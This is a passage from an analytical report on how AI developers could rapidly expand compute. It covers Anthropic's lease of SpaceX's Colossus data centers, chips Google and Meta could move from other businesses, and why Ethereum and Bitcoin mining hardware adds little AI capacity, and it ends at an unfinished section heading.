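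Customers might not come back after a long interruption. GPT-5 was OpenAI's leading model for only four months before the company replaced it, and by then Google's Gemini 3 Pro had arguably overtaken it. Users who can switch that easily would have little reason to wait half a year for a suspended service. OpenAI could probably survive the lost income for a while. It earned around $2.1 billion in February 2026 and, according to Jacobs, raised $122 billion in March, nearly five years of sales at that rate. But investors provided that money expecting revenue to grow, and OpenAI has already committed some of it to long-term purchases in many of its deals with chipmakers and cloud companies.

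A developer could avoid most of these losses by freezing the size of its serving fleet instead of closing its service. If a company splits its chips evenly between serving and research, and its compute grows fourfold a year, it has twice as many chips after six months. Giving all the new chips to research would triple research compute instead of doubling it, a gain factor of 1.5 over ordinary growth. No existing user would lose access, but the company would have to turn new customers away. OpenAI did that in September 2026, though to protect its service while it added capacity.

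## How Anthropic rented a rival's data center, Colossus 1

A developer that doesn't want to take chips from its researchers or turn customers away can rent more chips from another company. Anthropic did this on a very large scale in the spring of 2026. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had planned for roughly tenfold growth that year, but the company was on course for 80-fold growth, according to The Decoder's *How Anthropic's 80x growth blew past its own infrastructure*. Subscribers were complaining about Claude's outages and usage limits.

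On 6 May Anthropic announced that it would take over all the capacity of Colossus 1, the data center in Memphis, Tennessee, that xAI had built to train its Grok models. Anthropic said this capacity included more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 Nvidia chips, and expected to have it "within the month". It said the chips would serve subscribers to its Pro and Max plans. The same day, it raised several usage limits and credited the increases to this agreement and its other recent compute deals.

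Those other deals were larger but slower. Amazon was to supply nearly 1 GW of new capacity by the end of 2026, and a 5 GW agreement with Google and the chip designer Broadcom would begin delivering capacity in 2027. Colossus 1, by contrast, had been fully operational since December 2024, according to Barchart's *The 180-Day Lease Holding Up SpaceX's $2 Trillion IPO*.

The two companies made the deal despite their rivalry. In February Elon Musk called Claude "misanthropic and evil", but in May he wrote that he had spent much of the previous week with senior Anthropic staff and was impressed. The timing suggests that the companies settled much of the deal in days or weeks, though their lawyers may have started earlier.

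### The price and the way out

SpaceX, which had absorbed xAI, disclosed the price on 20 May in the prospectus for its share sale. Anthropic agreed to pay $1.25 billion a month through May 2029, with a reduced fee in May and June while the capacity came into service (quoted in Willison, 2026). The agreements also covered part of Colossus 2, SpaceX's newer site in Memphis. Either company could end the agreements on 90 days' notice.

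*Anthropic and SpaceX*, from the newsletter Cape Fear Advisors (2026), compares the two companies' filings and finds more detail in the final prospectus of 12 June. By then the agreements covered about 325,000 Nvidia chips across both sites, and neither company could give notice in the first three months.

Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic to Pay SpaceX Nearly $45 Billion for Computing Deal* (2026) added up the payments over three years, but Musk objected to that reading. Gizmodo quotes him describing the agreement as a 180-day lease with 90 days' notice "thereafter". Taken literally, his wording gives a minimum of 270 days, while the prospectus implies about 180. Anthropic's firm commitment was therefore at most $7.5 billion under the prospectus's terms, or $11.25 billion under Musk's.

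The companies then enlarged the deal. In October Anthropic filed for its own share sale and disclosed that it might spend up to $120.5 billion with SpaceX by 2029. The payments would reach about $3.1 billion a month once SpaceX had delivered all the capacity, which Anthropic expected it to do in December. According to IBTimes UK's *'Misanthropic and Evil'*, neither company can give notice before January 2027 under one agreement and March 2027 under the other. The notice period is 90 days, so the earliest they could exit is between April and June 2027.

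### What Anthropic gained

Epoch AI puts Colossus 1 at about 300,000 H100e. Anthropic had about 1.19 million at the end of 2025, so the lease gives

k = (1.19 + 0.30) / 1.19 ≈ 1.25

t = ln 1.25 / ln 4 ≈ 0.16 years, or about two months of fourfold yearly growth.

This is an upper estimate for Colossus 1 alone, because Anthropic's fleet had grown by May. If the fleet was growing fourfold a year, it would have reached about 1.9 million H100e by the announcement. Colossus 1 would then have added 16%, equal to five or six weeks of growth at that rate.

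The chips at Colossus 2 raise the gain again. The two published chip counts differ by about 105,000, and Tom Brown, Anthropic's chief compute officer, said the company would add Nvidia GB200s at Colossus 2 throughout June, according to The Deep Dive's *SpaceX S-1 Reveals Anthropic Is Paying $1.25 Billion a Month*. A GB200 chip has about two and a half times the peak speed of an H100, so if all 105,000 were GB200s, they would add around 260,000 H100e, almost as much as Colossus 1. The two sites together would give a k of about 1.3 on the May fleet, or a little over two months.

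Part of those two months may not be extra, because Anthropic rents most of its compute and developers achieve fourfold growth partly through leases like this one. The deal's speed is more remarkable than its size. In Epoch's breakdown of lead times by investment size, renting is nearly immediate only for investments below $30 million. Anthropic agreed to pay about forty times that amount every month and still expected its first site within weeks.

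Only the May transfer clearly diverted chips that were already running. The expansion later in the year probably relies on hardware that SpaceX was still installing, since Epoch reports that the company planned to enlarge Colossus 2 to around 1.4 million H100 equivalents.

### Why SpaceX had a data center to spare

Musk explained the lease by saying that SpaceXAI "had already moved training to Colossus 2", according to Morningstar's *Anthropic strikes SpaceX deal to fuel Claude Code growth*. SpaceX told investors that the lease was a chance to "monetize unused compute capacity". But Cape Fear Advisors' *SpaceX, Adding It Up* points out that SpaceX also warned them it needed significantly more AI chips than it could currently get. A company short of chips has little reason to leave 220,000 of them unused, unless those particular chips are hard for it to use.

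Bloomberg's sources described such difficulties, and Constantin (2026) summarizes their account in *SpaceX rented Colossus 1 to Anthropic*. They said SpaceX ran into delays when it tried to connect Colossus 1 to two other campuses more than ten miles away, and that an aging network and a mix of chip generations made the problem worse. SpaceX's newer sites use only Nvidia Blackwell chips. Constantin concludes that SpaceX could not make Colossus 1 work for its own models, which goes somewhat further than the evidence. The reported delays arose when SpaceX connected the sites, and a data center that works poorly in a training run across three campuses can still train a model well on its own.

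Analysts at Mirae Asset Securities, a South Korean investment bank, put more weight on the chips. Tom's Hardware's *Musk's Colossus 1 AI supercomputer's inefficient mixed-architecture design* reports their count of roughly 150,000 H100s, 50,000 H200s and 20,000 GB200s, which xAI had installed as supplies arrived. It also says xAI's chips had a reported utilization of 11%, against 40% or more at Meta and Google. This suggests that the cluster did about a quarter of the arithmetic that a well-run one of the same size would have done. The article treats the other 89% as waste, but no large training run comes close to 100% utilization.

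Money was probably a reason too. SpaceX's AI business lost $2.5 billion on revenue of $818 million in the first quarter of 2026, according to Barchart, and the company was about to go public. At the full rate, one month's rent from Anthropic exceeded the AI business's revenue for that quarter.

### What one slow group does to a training run

Suppose a cluster doing synchronous training has ten groups of chips, and each group receives one unit of work per step. If nine groups finish in one second and the tenth takes two, the nine sit idle for one second at every step.

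| Arrangement | Time per step | Units of work per second |
|---|---|---|
| Nine fast groups alone | 1 second | 9 |
| Nine fast groups and one slow, equal shares | 2 seconds | 5 |
| Nine fast groups and one slow, shares matched to speed | 1.05 seconds | 9.5 |

When engineers split the work equally, the cluster performs much worse with the slow group than without it. They can recover nearly all of the loss by giving the slow group half as much work, but they have to write and tune software for each type of chip, and the chips' different memory sizes limit how they can divide a model.

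The same arithmetic suggests that mixed chips alone did not cause Colossus 1's low utilization. By Mirae's count, 200,000 of the chips were H100s or H200s, which have the same peak speed, though the H200 has more memory. The 20,000 GB200s bring the site's total to about 250,000 H100e, somewhat below Epoch's figure. If every GB200 slowed to the speed of an H100, the cluster would perform like 220,000 H100s. That 12% loss is far too small to explain a drop in utilization from 40% to 11%.

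Stalls and faults can do more damage, because the risk grows with the number of chips. As an illustration, if each chip had a 1 in 200,000 chance of stalling during a given step, a cluster of 1,000 chips would have to wait in about 0.5% of its steps, while a cluster of 220,000 would have to wait in about two-thirds of them. A very large cluster therefore needs much more reliable chips and networks than a small one to run equally well.

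Slow links between sites have a similar effect. Suppose ten groups of chips in one building each complete one unit of work in a second, then spend a tenth of a second exchanging results. Together they complete about 9.1 units per second. If the developer adds an identical building, but the connection between the two is so slow that the exchange takes a full second, each step produces 20 units in two seconds, or 10 per second. Training is only 10% faster with twice as many chips, so the developer would do better to use the second building for something else.

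Ten miles adds little delay, since light crosses that much optical fiber in under a tenth of a millisecond. Even so, the delay matters if the chips have to exchange many small messages within each step, and bandwidth matters even more. SpaceX could presumably have improved the links by replacing network equipment, if it was willing to pay for the work and wait for it. Projects that train over ordinary internet connections have a much worse version of the same problem.

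### Why the site suits inference

Inference avoids most of these problems because the copies of a model run independently. If the ten groups in the example served customers, the nine fast ones would each handle one unit per second and the slow one half a unit, for a total of 9.5. Nobody would need to match each group's share of the work to its speed, because software can send each request to whichever group is free, and the older chips would handle fewer requests. Claude takes several seconds to write a reply, so a customer will not notice the added delay of sending data across Memphis.

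The Deep Dive reports that the compute would go mainly to inference for Claude subscribers, which agrees with Anthropic's announcement. IDC's *Anthropic, SpaceXAI, and the New Compute Race in AI* (2026) says the capacity is for both training and inference. The hardware can do both, and the GB200s at Colossus 2 would probably suit training better than the mix of chips at Colossus 1.

Renting chips for inference can still help research, because a developer that moves customers to a rented site can give its researchers the chips those customers were using. Those chips may be in better-connected clusters than the rented ones. At the end of 2025, Anthropic had Amazon Trainium2 chips equivalent to about 500,000 H100s on a single campus in Indiana, according to Epoch. It trains and runs Claude on Amazon's, Google's and Nvidia's chips, so it can move customers between them more easily than a developer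 whose software works on only one kind.

If half of Anthropic's compute served customers, which is Amodei's rough estimate for the industry as a whole, research would have had about 960,000 H100e of a 1.9 million H100e fleet. If Colossus 1 had then taken over serving customers from 300,000 H100e of older chips, and all of those chips had moved to research, research compute would have risen by a factor of 1.3. That increase is equivalent to a little over two months of compute growth, compared with five or six weeks when the same chips are measured against the whole fleet.

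There is no direct evidence that Anthropic did this. Its customers wanted more compute than it could supply, and it raised their limits on the day it announced the lease, so much of the new capacity probably went to them. Even so, the lease may have protected research. Without Colossus 1, Anthropic might have had to take chips from its researchers, as OpenAI did when its image generator went viral.

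### The limits of renting

Anthropic's rent of $1.25 billion a month for 325,000 chips comes to about $5.30 per chip-hour, and Epoch suspects that this includes a large premium. Mirae's analysts had estimated that Colossus 1 alone could earn $5–6 billion a year, or roughly $2.60 to $3.10 per chip-hour. The newer chips at Colossus 2 account for some of the difference. If the two sites provided 560,000 H100e, the price was about $3 per H100e-hour, at the top of the $1.50–3 range that Epoch used to estimate the cost of GPT-4.5.

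Anthropic could pay because its revenue was growing quickly. At revenue of $30 billion a year, the lease would have taken half of its income, and the yearly rent was more than it had spent on all its compute in 2025. A developer without such revenue would need very patient investors. Competition between tenants also raises the price for everyone. Epoch reports that the hourly price of renting AI chips rose by about 30% in early 2026, and names OpenAI and Anthropic as the most likely causes.

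Few data centers of this size are available at any price. Other customers have reserved much of the world's compute under long contracts, although Epoch notes that a rich developer may be able to buy out those contracts. Anthropic's own agreements with Google, Amazon and Microsoft are mostly non-cancellable, and it must pay even for capacity it doesn't use, according to Infobae's *Anthropic pagará hasta USD 120.500 millones a SpaceX por cómputo* (2026). Such contracts protect a tenant from losing its chips, but they stop other developers from renting those chips at short notice.

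SpaceX's short notice period made a quick deal possible, but it also lets SpaceX take the chips back. Musk said that SpaceX had asked for the short term. In June the company told the US securities regulator that, if the agreements ended, the capacity "would easily be redeployed to other customers" or used for its own models. Demand from other companies supports that claim. *SpaceX Reflection AI deal* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Reflection AI, another developer, agreed later that month to pay SpaceX $150 million a month through 2029. Google has also signed a lease.

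By November there was public speculation that the lease might end early. An unconfirmed summary of an Anthropic meeting with analysts suggested that it would not continue past mid-2027. Infobae reports that Musk replied that SpaceX was willing to take the capacity back but that he expected the opposite. Nobody had reported a notice of cancellation. Anthropic would find the loss hard to absorb. At $3.1 billion a month, it would be paying SpaceX $9.3 billion a quarter, compared with the $5.6 billion it spent on compute from all suppliers in the second quarter of 2026. Ninety days is also far too short to build a replacement.

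SpaceX has a financial reason to keep the tenant. An unnamed "Customer B" provided 34.5% of SpaceX's revenue in the third quarter, and Bloomberg's source identified that customer as Anthropic. The arrangement is most fragile if SpaceX comes to believe that a few hundred thousand more chips would put its own models ahead, because the rent might then no longer seem worth having. That situation is also the one that matters most for a sudden acceleration of AI progress.

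Colossus 1 held 300,000 H100e, nearly half of the roughly 620,000 that SpaceXAI had at the end of 2025. For SpaceXAI, giving up that compute was equivalent to losing almost six months of growth at a fourfold annual rate, while Anthropic gained two months at most from the same chips. SpaceX could spare the site largely because it had already built Colossus 2. The real loss was probably much smaller than six months, because SpaceXAI had been getting little out of Colossus 1 and could train Grok 5, its next model, at Colossus 2.

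## What Google and Meta could take from their other businesses

Google and Meta each own more AI chips than their AI labs use, so either could give its lab more compute without renting from a rival. Epoch AI estimates that at the end of 2025 Google was operating 3.4 million H100e and Meta 1.7 million, and that each lab used roughly half of its parent's total. The rest served cloud customers, advertisers and the companies' other products.

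### How the companies divide their chips

Half of Google's machine-learning compute serves its cloud business, and part of that half runs DeepMind's Gemini models, because Google counts businesses' use of Gemini as cloud. Epoch AI guesses that Gemini uses about 35% of the cloud half. The rest goes to customers who rent chips, including Anthropic, or who use other developers' models on Google's servers. Epoch attributes 57% of the non-cloud half to DeepMind, for its research and for consumer products such as the Gemini app. The other 43% supports advertising, translation, maps, self-driving cars and much else.

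Applied to the running chips, these shares leave about 1.1 million H100e with outside cloud customers and 0.7 million with Google's other internal uses.

Meta's other chips mostly run recommender systems, which choose the posts, videos and advertisements that each user sees. The largest of these are transformers, the same type of neural network used in language models, and Meta trains them on thousands of chips. Analysts on a podcast in mid-2025 estimated that recommenders used 50 to 60% of Meta's chips. Epoch's median estimate for the end of 2025 is 48%, or roughly 0.8 million H100 equivalents.

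### The most each laboratory could gain

If each laboratory took over every chip its parent was running, its compute would roughly double.

| | Google | Meta |
|---|---|---|
| Chips owned, end of 2025 (million H100e) | 5.0 | 2.3 |
| Chips running | 3.4 | 1.7 |
| Used by the AI laboratory | 1.6 | 1.0, including 0.1 rented |
| Gain factor k | 2.2 | 1.8 |
| Time equivalent at fourfold yearly growth | 6.7 months | 5.2 months |

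Fourfold growth is a fair yardstick here, since Epoch's estimates imply that DeepMind's compute grew 3.8-fold in 2025 and the Meta laboratory's fourfold.

Earlier figures give a higher ceiling. In May 2026 Epoch AI put Google's deployed chips at around 4 million H100e, assuming each chip took one quarter to enter service, and Meta's owned chips at 2.3 million. Dividing those totals by the laboratories' compute gives a k of about 2.5 for Google (eight months) and 2.3 for Meta (seven months). But Meta's total includes chips it had not yet installed, and the Google calculation assumes a longer installation time for DeepMind's chips than for the whole fleet. The lower figures in the table avoid both problems.

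The laboratories' shares are a much larger source of uncertainty. For Google, k is one divided by DeepMind's share of the company's running chips. Epoch's 90% range for that share is 32 to 67%, which puts k between 1.5 and 3.1, or between three and a half and ten months of growth. The research firm SemiAnalysis estimated that training and research at DeepMind alone took about 40% of Google's compute. If so, adding the chips that run Gemini for users could easily push DeepMind's share past half and k below 2. For Meta's own chips, a range of 33 to 81% gives a k between 1.2 and 3.0.

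Meta's figure also depends on how much compute it rents. In late 2025 the company signed contracts with CoreWeave, Google, Oracle and Nebius, another cloud company, that would cost about $7–8 billion a year once all the capacity was running. Little of it was running at the end of the year. Epoch AI estimates 91,000 H100e, with a range from zero to 279,000, and assigns all of it to the AI laboratory. At the price Epoch assumes, about $1.34 per H100e-hour, the full contracts would supply around 640,000. With that larger base, taking over the recommenders' chips would increase the laboratory's compute by a factor of only 1.5, equivalent to less than four months.

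Google would gain more if it also stopped running Gemini for its users and used the chips only for research. Epoch's evidence weakly suggests that DeepMind used about 1 million H100e for research at the end of 2025. Giving research the whole running fleet would then mean a k of 3.4, or ten and a half months.

### What cloud customers and advertising would cost

Google would find it hard to take chips from its cloud customers, who have contracts and could move to Amazon or Microsoft. Google Cloud's revenue doubled in a year to $30.7 billion in the third quarter of 2026, with an operating profit of $11.1 billion, according to IBTimes UK's *Investors Dump Alphabet Stock After Profit Miss*. If Google honored those contracts and took only the 0.7 million H100e it uses internally for other work, DeepMind's k would fall to about 1.5, worth a little over three months. Google told investors to expect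 slightly more than half of its machine-learning compute to go to the cloud business in 2026, so it was planning to shift chips slightly toward the cloud.

Google could also wait for contracts to end and give the chips to DeepMind instead of renting them out again. That would avoid breaking any promises, but a contract lasting several years would delay the transfer for about as long as building a new data center would take.

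Meta has fewer outside customers to worry about, but its recommenders help earn nearly all its money. At $1.34 per H100e-hour, using 0.8 million H100e for a year costs a little under $10 billion. Meta's advertising brings in more than $200 billion a year, so if taking the chips away cut that revenue by just 5%, Meta would lose as much as it would pay to rent the same compute elsewhere. Turning off the recommenders makes financial sense only if Meta can't rent enough chips.

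Meta could probably take some of these chips without hurting sales immediately. It uses them both to train new recommenders and to run existing ones, and the existing ones would keep working if training paused. Recommendations would presumably get worse as users' interests changed and new posts appeared. Meta doesn't disclose how many chips each task uses, so the number that a pause would free is unknown.

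Advertising also helps pay for new chips. In the third quarter of 2026 it brought Google $82 billion, almost two-thirds of the revenue of its parent, Alphabet. Alphabet still spent $9.1 billion more on data centers and other capital projects than its operations generated in cash. Meta (2026) reported the same kind of shortfall, of $2.1 billion. A large fall in advertising revenue would therefore force either company to borrow more, use up its savings or build less.

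Alphabet could sustain this for much longer than Meta. It had $265 billion in cash and marketable securities, enough for about five quarters of capital spending at the third-quarter rate. Meta's $82 billion would cover just over two quarters of its own. A company planning a six-month push might accept the loss of income, especially if it expected the result to be worth far more than half a year of advertising income.

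The hardware is a smaller obstacle than it might seem. Three-quarters of Google's computing power is in tensor processing units (TPUs), the company's own AI chips, which DeepMind already uses for most of its work. Most of both companies' compute is also new. Judging by Epoch's estimates of what they owned at the end of 2024 and 2025, Google bought over 70% of its compute during 2025 and Meta about 64%. However, a fifth of Meta's compute is in AMD chips, and engineers would have to adapt software written for Nvidia chips to run on them. The companies' AI laboratories may also have received the best new chips first, which would leave advertising with older ones that are less useful for a final training run.

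### Google's lease from SpaceX

In June 2026 Google agreed to rent about 110,000 Nvidia chips from SpaceX, although it owned more AI compute than any other company. It will pay $920 million a month from October 2026 through June 2029, according to The Next Web's *Google will pay SpaceX $920 million a month for AI compute*. Google would pay a reduced fee while SpaceX gradually delivered the chips through September. If SpaceX missed the 30 September deadline, Google could cancel after a month's grace or accept fewer chips at a lower price. Google described the lease as "bridge capacity" to meet unexpectedly high demand for Gemini Enterprise, its agent platform for businesses.

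If the SpaceX chips are from Nvidia's Blackwell generation, as Epoch AI presumes, they amount to about 280,000 H100 equivalents (H100e). That is 8% of the compute Google was running at the end of 2025, and a smaller share of what it had by October. Google could have freed up that much compute by reallocating less than half of the chips it uses internally outside DeepMind. Instead, it chose to pay SpaceX about $4.50 per H100e-hour, although Epoch roughly estimates that Google's own TPUs cost under $1 per H100e-hour.

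The simplest explanation for the lease is that Google was already earning more from its existing chips than SpaceX charged, or that reassigning them would have broken contracts. If so, even the company with the most chips found it easier to rent compute than to free up its own. Google was also short of time. It agreed to the lease in early June and expected full capacity by October, while a large data center would have taken a year or more to build.

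Google also had a financial reason to sign, because it owned about 5% of SpaceX, which was about to sell shares to the public. The Decoder's *SpaceX signs $920 million per month deal with Google* notes that this gave Google a direct interest in a successful sale, and that the lease advertised Google's AI products while public attention was intense. Either company can end the agreement on 90 days' notice after 31 December 2026, so Google had committed to about six months at the full price, or $5.5 billion. Google's stake would gain that much if SpaceX's value rose about 6% above the expected $1.75 trillion or so. That was possible, but it was a risky way to recover the money if Google had no use for the chips. By the third quarter, Alphabet was reporting an unrealized loss connected to its SpaceX investment.

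Alderson's *xAI is looking more like a datacentre REIT than a frontier lab* (2026) concludes that the share sale probably played some part but the chip shortage was real. He adds that many other data centers were behind schedule, while SpaceX had finished its own unusually fast. In late October, Business Today's *SpaceX’s AI business gets a major boost from Anthropic* still described Google as a customer paying around $920 million a month. Google had therefore kept the lease for at least a few weeks after the delivery deadline, when it might have been able to leave.

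The lease is only indirect evidence about research. Google is paying this much for chips to serve customers, but it might still take chips from advertising if it believed that a few months of faster research would decide the competition.

### Meta's shift toward its laboratory

Meta has moved toward diverting compute from its other businesses, though perhaps not far. Early in 2025 it said that most of that year's capital spending would go to its core business, including recommenders. Later that year it hired heavily for its new laboratory, and its chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, promised the staff "industry-leading levels of compute". SemiAnalysis attributes about half of the compute Meta added in 2025 to the laboratory.

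Epoch AI estimates that the laboratory's share of Meta's running chips rose from 45% at the end of 2024 to 52% a year later. The laboratory's compute grew much more, from 248,000 H100e to about 1 million. Meta's whole running fleet tripled over the year, and most of the laboratory's increase came from new chips. At its old share of the larger fleet, the laboratory would have had about 770,000 H100e. The change in share added another 120,000, equal to a little over one month of growth, and rented chips added about 90,000. Epoch's share estimates are too rough to establish even that small shift with confidence.

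In May 2026 Epoch AI thought it plausible that Meta's compute had since shifted significantly toward frontier AI, but had no figure for the change. Meta's third-quarter results show no obvious damage to advertising. Meta showed 10% more advertisements than a year earlier and charged 14% more for each. Zuckerberg also announced Muse Wonder, which he called Meta's first frontier model. Meta could have improved both businesses by buying more chips, without moving any from advertising to AI.

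Google or Meta could also give its laboratory a larger share of compute by adding no new chips to the fleet that runs its recommenders, much as OpenAI could freeze its serving fleet. If the company's running fleet tripled again in a year and all the new chips went to the laboratory, the laboratory would have about 1.6 times as much compute as under an even split, a gain equivalent to about four months of growth. AI 2027, a forecast published in 2025, assumes that Google and Meta will go much further and devote 80 to 90% of their compute to frontier AI.

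### The chips meant for Tesla

Elon Musk has moved chips between companies he runs but doesn't wholly own. In June 2024 CNBC reported on internal Nvidia emails showing that he had redirected chips reserved for the carmaker Tesla to X, his social media company, and xAI. A December 2023 memo described a swap in which X would receive 12,000 H100s meant for Tesla, and Tesla would receive 12,000 from X's orders for January and June 2024. CNBC calculated that this delayed Tesla's receipt of more than $500 million worth of chips by months.

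Musk replied that Tesla had nowhere to turn the chips on and that they would have sat in a warehouse. If he was right, Tesla lost little by waiting, because its buildings were causing the delay. The 12,000 chips were few compared with the roughly 200,000 H100e that xAI had by the end of 2024, but xAI trained Grok 2 that year on only 20,000 H100s, and the extra chips could have made a cluster of that size 60% larger. Musk's swap redirected new deliveries, so no running service had to shut down. Tesla's other shareholders had reason to object, because their company had to wait and they had no automatic claim on what X or xAI gained.

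## What cryptocurrency miners' hardware can be used for

Some cryptocurrency miners have moved into AI hosting. A mining company may own graphics cards, mining chips, and a site with a large power connection. An AI developer could use the cards and the site, but not the mining chips, which can do nothing except mine.

Miners compete to guess a number. They run each guess through a hash function, a formula that turns any input into an unpredictable output. The first miner whose output falls below a target adds the next batch of transactions and earns new coins. The only way to win more often is to guess faster, so miners bought whatever hardware made the most guesses for the least electricity.

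### The graphics cards that Ethereum released

Miners of Ethereum, the largest cryptocurrency after Bitcoin, mostly used graphics cards, which people also buy for games and machine learning. Ethereum mining ended on 15 September 2022 with a change to the network's rules called the Merge. Participants now put up coins as security instead of guessing numbers.

*Ethereum's Merge Completed Without a Hitch, GPUs Are Free* (Tom's Hardware, 2022) put Ethereum's final mining speed at about 900 trillion hashes per second. Reaching that speed would take 9.5 million RTX 3080s, a fast Nvidia gaming card. Many miners used older, slower cards, so the article's guess was that the true number was closer to 20 million.

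*Ethereum Emissions* (McDonald, 2021) provides a check on this guess. It collected benchmarks of mining hardware and found that by the time of the Merge a typical card made about 0.48 million hashes per second per watt. The median card drew 109 watts. The network's cards therefore needed about 1.9 billion watts in total, which is enough for 17 million cards. At 0.40 million hashes per second per watt, the low end of McDonald's efficiency range, the estimate rises to 21 million cards.

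Miners used a wide range of cards. According to November 2021 data from the mining software HiveOS, 55% of its users' cards came from Nvidia and the rest from AMD. Nvidia's RTX 3070 made up 17% of the Nvidia cards, and AMD's much older RX 580 made up 33% of the AMD cards. Both had 8 gigabytes of memory, a tenth of an H100's.

Treating every Nvidia card as an RTX 3070 and every AMD card as an RX 580 gives a rough conversion to H100e. By the makers' specifications, the RTX 3070 performs about 163 trillion 8-bit operations per second and the RX 580 about 6 trillion, compared with 1,979 trillion for the H100.

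| | Cards | Speed of each (trillion operations per second) | Total (million H100e) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 11 million | 163 | 11 × 163 ÷ 1,979 = 0.91 |
| AMD | 9 million | 6 | 9 × 6 ÷ 1,979 = 0.03 |
| Both | 20 million | | 0.93 |

If the network had instead consisted of 9.5 million RTX 3080s, at 238 trillion operations each, the total would be 1.1 million H100e. Both estimates are probably too high, because many miners still used older Nvidia cards such as the GTX 1080, which lack the special circuits for multiplying matrices that make the RTX 3070 fast. If half of the Nvidia cards lacked these circuits, the total would be roughly half a million H100e.

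Even the higher estimates are small by current standards. A stock of 0.93 million H100e equals about 6% of the 16 million that Epoch AI estimates were operating at the end of 2025. Adding it to OpenAI's fleet at that date would have given a k of about 1.5, equivalent to less than four months of fourfold yearly growth. The cards looked far more important in 2022. OpenAI had only about 103,000 H100e at the end of 2023, more than a year after the Merge, so on paper the miners' cards could have multiplied its compute tenfold, equivalent to 20 months at the same growth rate.

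### Why the cards were worth less than their speed

Peak speed makes mining cards look better than they are. They compare badly with data-center chips on memory, bandwidth and software, the other differences between chips that Epoch AI lists.

Memory is the simplest example. Llama 3.1 405B has 405 billion parameters, the numbers a model learns in training. At one byte each, they fill 405 gigabytes. Six H100s can hold that much, but it would take 51 cards with 8 gigabytes each. McDonald found that most of Ethereum's mining came from machines with about six cards, so running the model would require spreading it over nine machines.

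Mining machines could barely communicate, because each card makes its guesses alone and reports only the rare success. A purpose-built machine could use as little as 20 watts for everything apart from its cards, which leaves little for a processor or network equipment. Miners also typically attached each card through a cheap cable that carried about a gigabyte per second at best, whereas the H100s in one server exchange data hundreds of times faster. The cards could have rendered images or run models small enough to fit on one card. Training a large model on them would have been much harder, and there is a separate literature on joining scattered cards over the internet to do this.

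AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* excludes such hardware because it counts only chips at least about a quarter as capable as an H100. That threshold is just below the A100, Nvidia's best data-center chip in 2021, and well above the RTX 3070, which has 8% of the H100's peak speed. Counting the miners' cards as zero AI compute goes a little too far, since a card that can run a small model has some value, but the threshold is reasonable for anyone interested in frontier developers.

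### Where the cards went

Other cryptocurrencies could take only a small part of the released hardware. The cryptocurrency news site The Block quoted an estimate by Ethan Vera of the mining company Luxor that other coins had room for about 100 trillion hashes per second, which left around 90% of the network with nothing to mine. Harper (2022), in *How Will the Ethereum Merge to Proof-of-Stake Impact the GPU Market?*, expected about 16% of the hardware to move to other coins eventually. He thought individual miners would sell or scrap the rest and industrial miners might use theirs for high-performance computing.

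Mining other coins quickly became unprofitable. Before the Merge, an RTX 3090, one of Nvidia's fastest gaming cards, earned about $2.80 a day. Just afterwards, Tom's Hardware found that the best alternative on one popular mining service paid 65 cents a day, while the card's electricity cost 80 cents. Many owners had expected this, and Harper reports that they sold their machines over the summer. Prices of the RTX 3070, 3080 and 3090 fell by about 60% in the year to August 2022.

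A developer that wanted the cards would have had to buy them from many sellers. The Block describes most of the network as small-scale and individual miners, and even an industrial purchase was a tiny share of the total. McDonald cites Hut 8, a mining company that spent $30 million on cards in 2021 and got 1.6 trillion hashes per second from them, less than 0.2% of the network's final speed.

The episode is weaker evidence than it first appears because the Merge came eleven weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, when far fewer companies were looking for AI compute. Buyers might try harder to buy mining hardware today, but Ethereum's miners no longer have a working fleet to sell.

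### CoreWeave's old cards and new chips

CoreWeave moved from cryptocurrency mining to AI, but its accounts show that the AI business runs on different hardware from its mining cards. Fortune (2024) describes how three commodities traders took up mining as a hobby, built an Ethereum mining company on Nvidia cards, and then turned it into a cloud company.

According to CoreWeave's *Prospectus*, published for its share sale in March 2025, the founders formed the company in September 2017 as The Atlantic Crypto Corporation. They renamed it in 2019, opened the cloud service in 2020 and stopped mining in September 2022, the month of the Merge. The Block confirms that CoreWeave was renting out chips for AI before then.

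| Year | CoreWeave's revenue | Spending on property and equipment |
|---|---|---|
| 2022 | $16 million | $72 million |
| 2023 | $229 million | $2.9 billion |
| 2024 | $1.9 billion | $8.7 billion |

In the two years after it stopped mining, CoreWeave spent about 160 times as much on equipment as it had in 2022. By the end of 2024 it ran more than 250,000 chips, most of them from Nvidia's Hopper generation, which includes the H100. Nvidia began shipping the H100 at about the time of the Merge, so those chips had never mined Ethereum. CoreWeave usually ordered the hardware for a customer when it signed that customer's contract.

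CoreWeave's customers would not have accepted used mining hardware. Their contracts specify Nvidia chips, which rules out the half of Ethereum mining cards that AMD made. CoreWeave does reuse old hardware, but the example it gives is the A100, which Nvidia designed for data centers.

Mining probably helped in other ways, though none of them shortened the wait for new chips. It taught the founders to run large numbers of graphics chips, and it brought in about $5 million of cash in 2022, which mattered to a company with $16 million of revenue.

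### Why a Bitcoin chip cannot run a model

Bitcoin miners long ago replaced graphics cards with application-specific integrated circuits (ASICs), chips designed for a single task. McDonald notes that these machines can mine only Bitcoin and related coins. One machine can make more than 100 trillion guesses per second, but this number can't be compared with the speed of an AI chip, which measures something different.

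For each guess, a Bitcoin chip does the following:

1. It takes a short summary of the new transactions and adds a trial number.
2. It applies a hash function called SHA-256 twice. Each pass has 64 rounds, in which the chip shifts bits, compares them and adds 32-bit numbers in a fixed order.
3. It checks whether the result is below the target. If not, it changes the trial number and starts again.

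A language model spends most of its time on matrix multiplication. To calculate one output, the chip multiplies each input by a parameter and adds up the products:

yᵢ = wᵢ₁x₁ + wᵢ₂x₂ + … + wᵢₙxₙ

To run a large AI model, a chip has to read billions of parameters from memory and multiply by each of them. A Bitcoin mining chip has no circuits for general multiplication, no large memory and no way to take in a model's parameters. New software cannot make it multiply by combining the additions and shifts it already performs, though that would be enough in principle, because its wiring permanently fixes the order of the steps and where intermediate results go. Designers left out everything that did not produce hashes because it would have used electricity for no gain.

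So the chips contribute zero H100e, regardless of their number or hash rate. They leave k at 1, and ln 1 is 0, so the time equivalent is also zero months. The same is true of the ASICs that a few Ethereum miners used, so the Ethereum network's hash rate slightly overstates how many graphics cards it had.

### The value of a site with power

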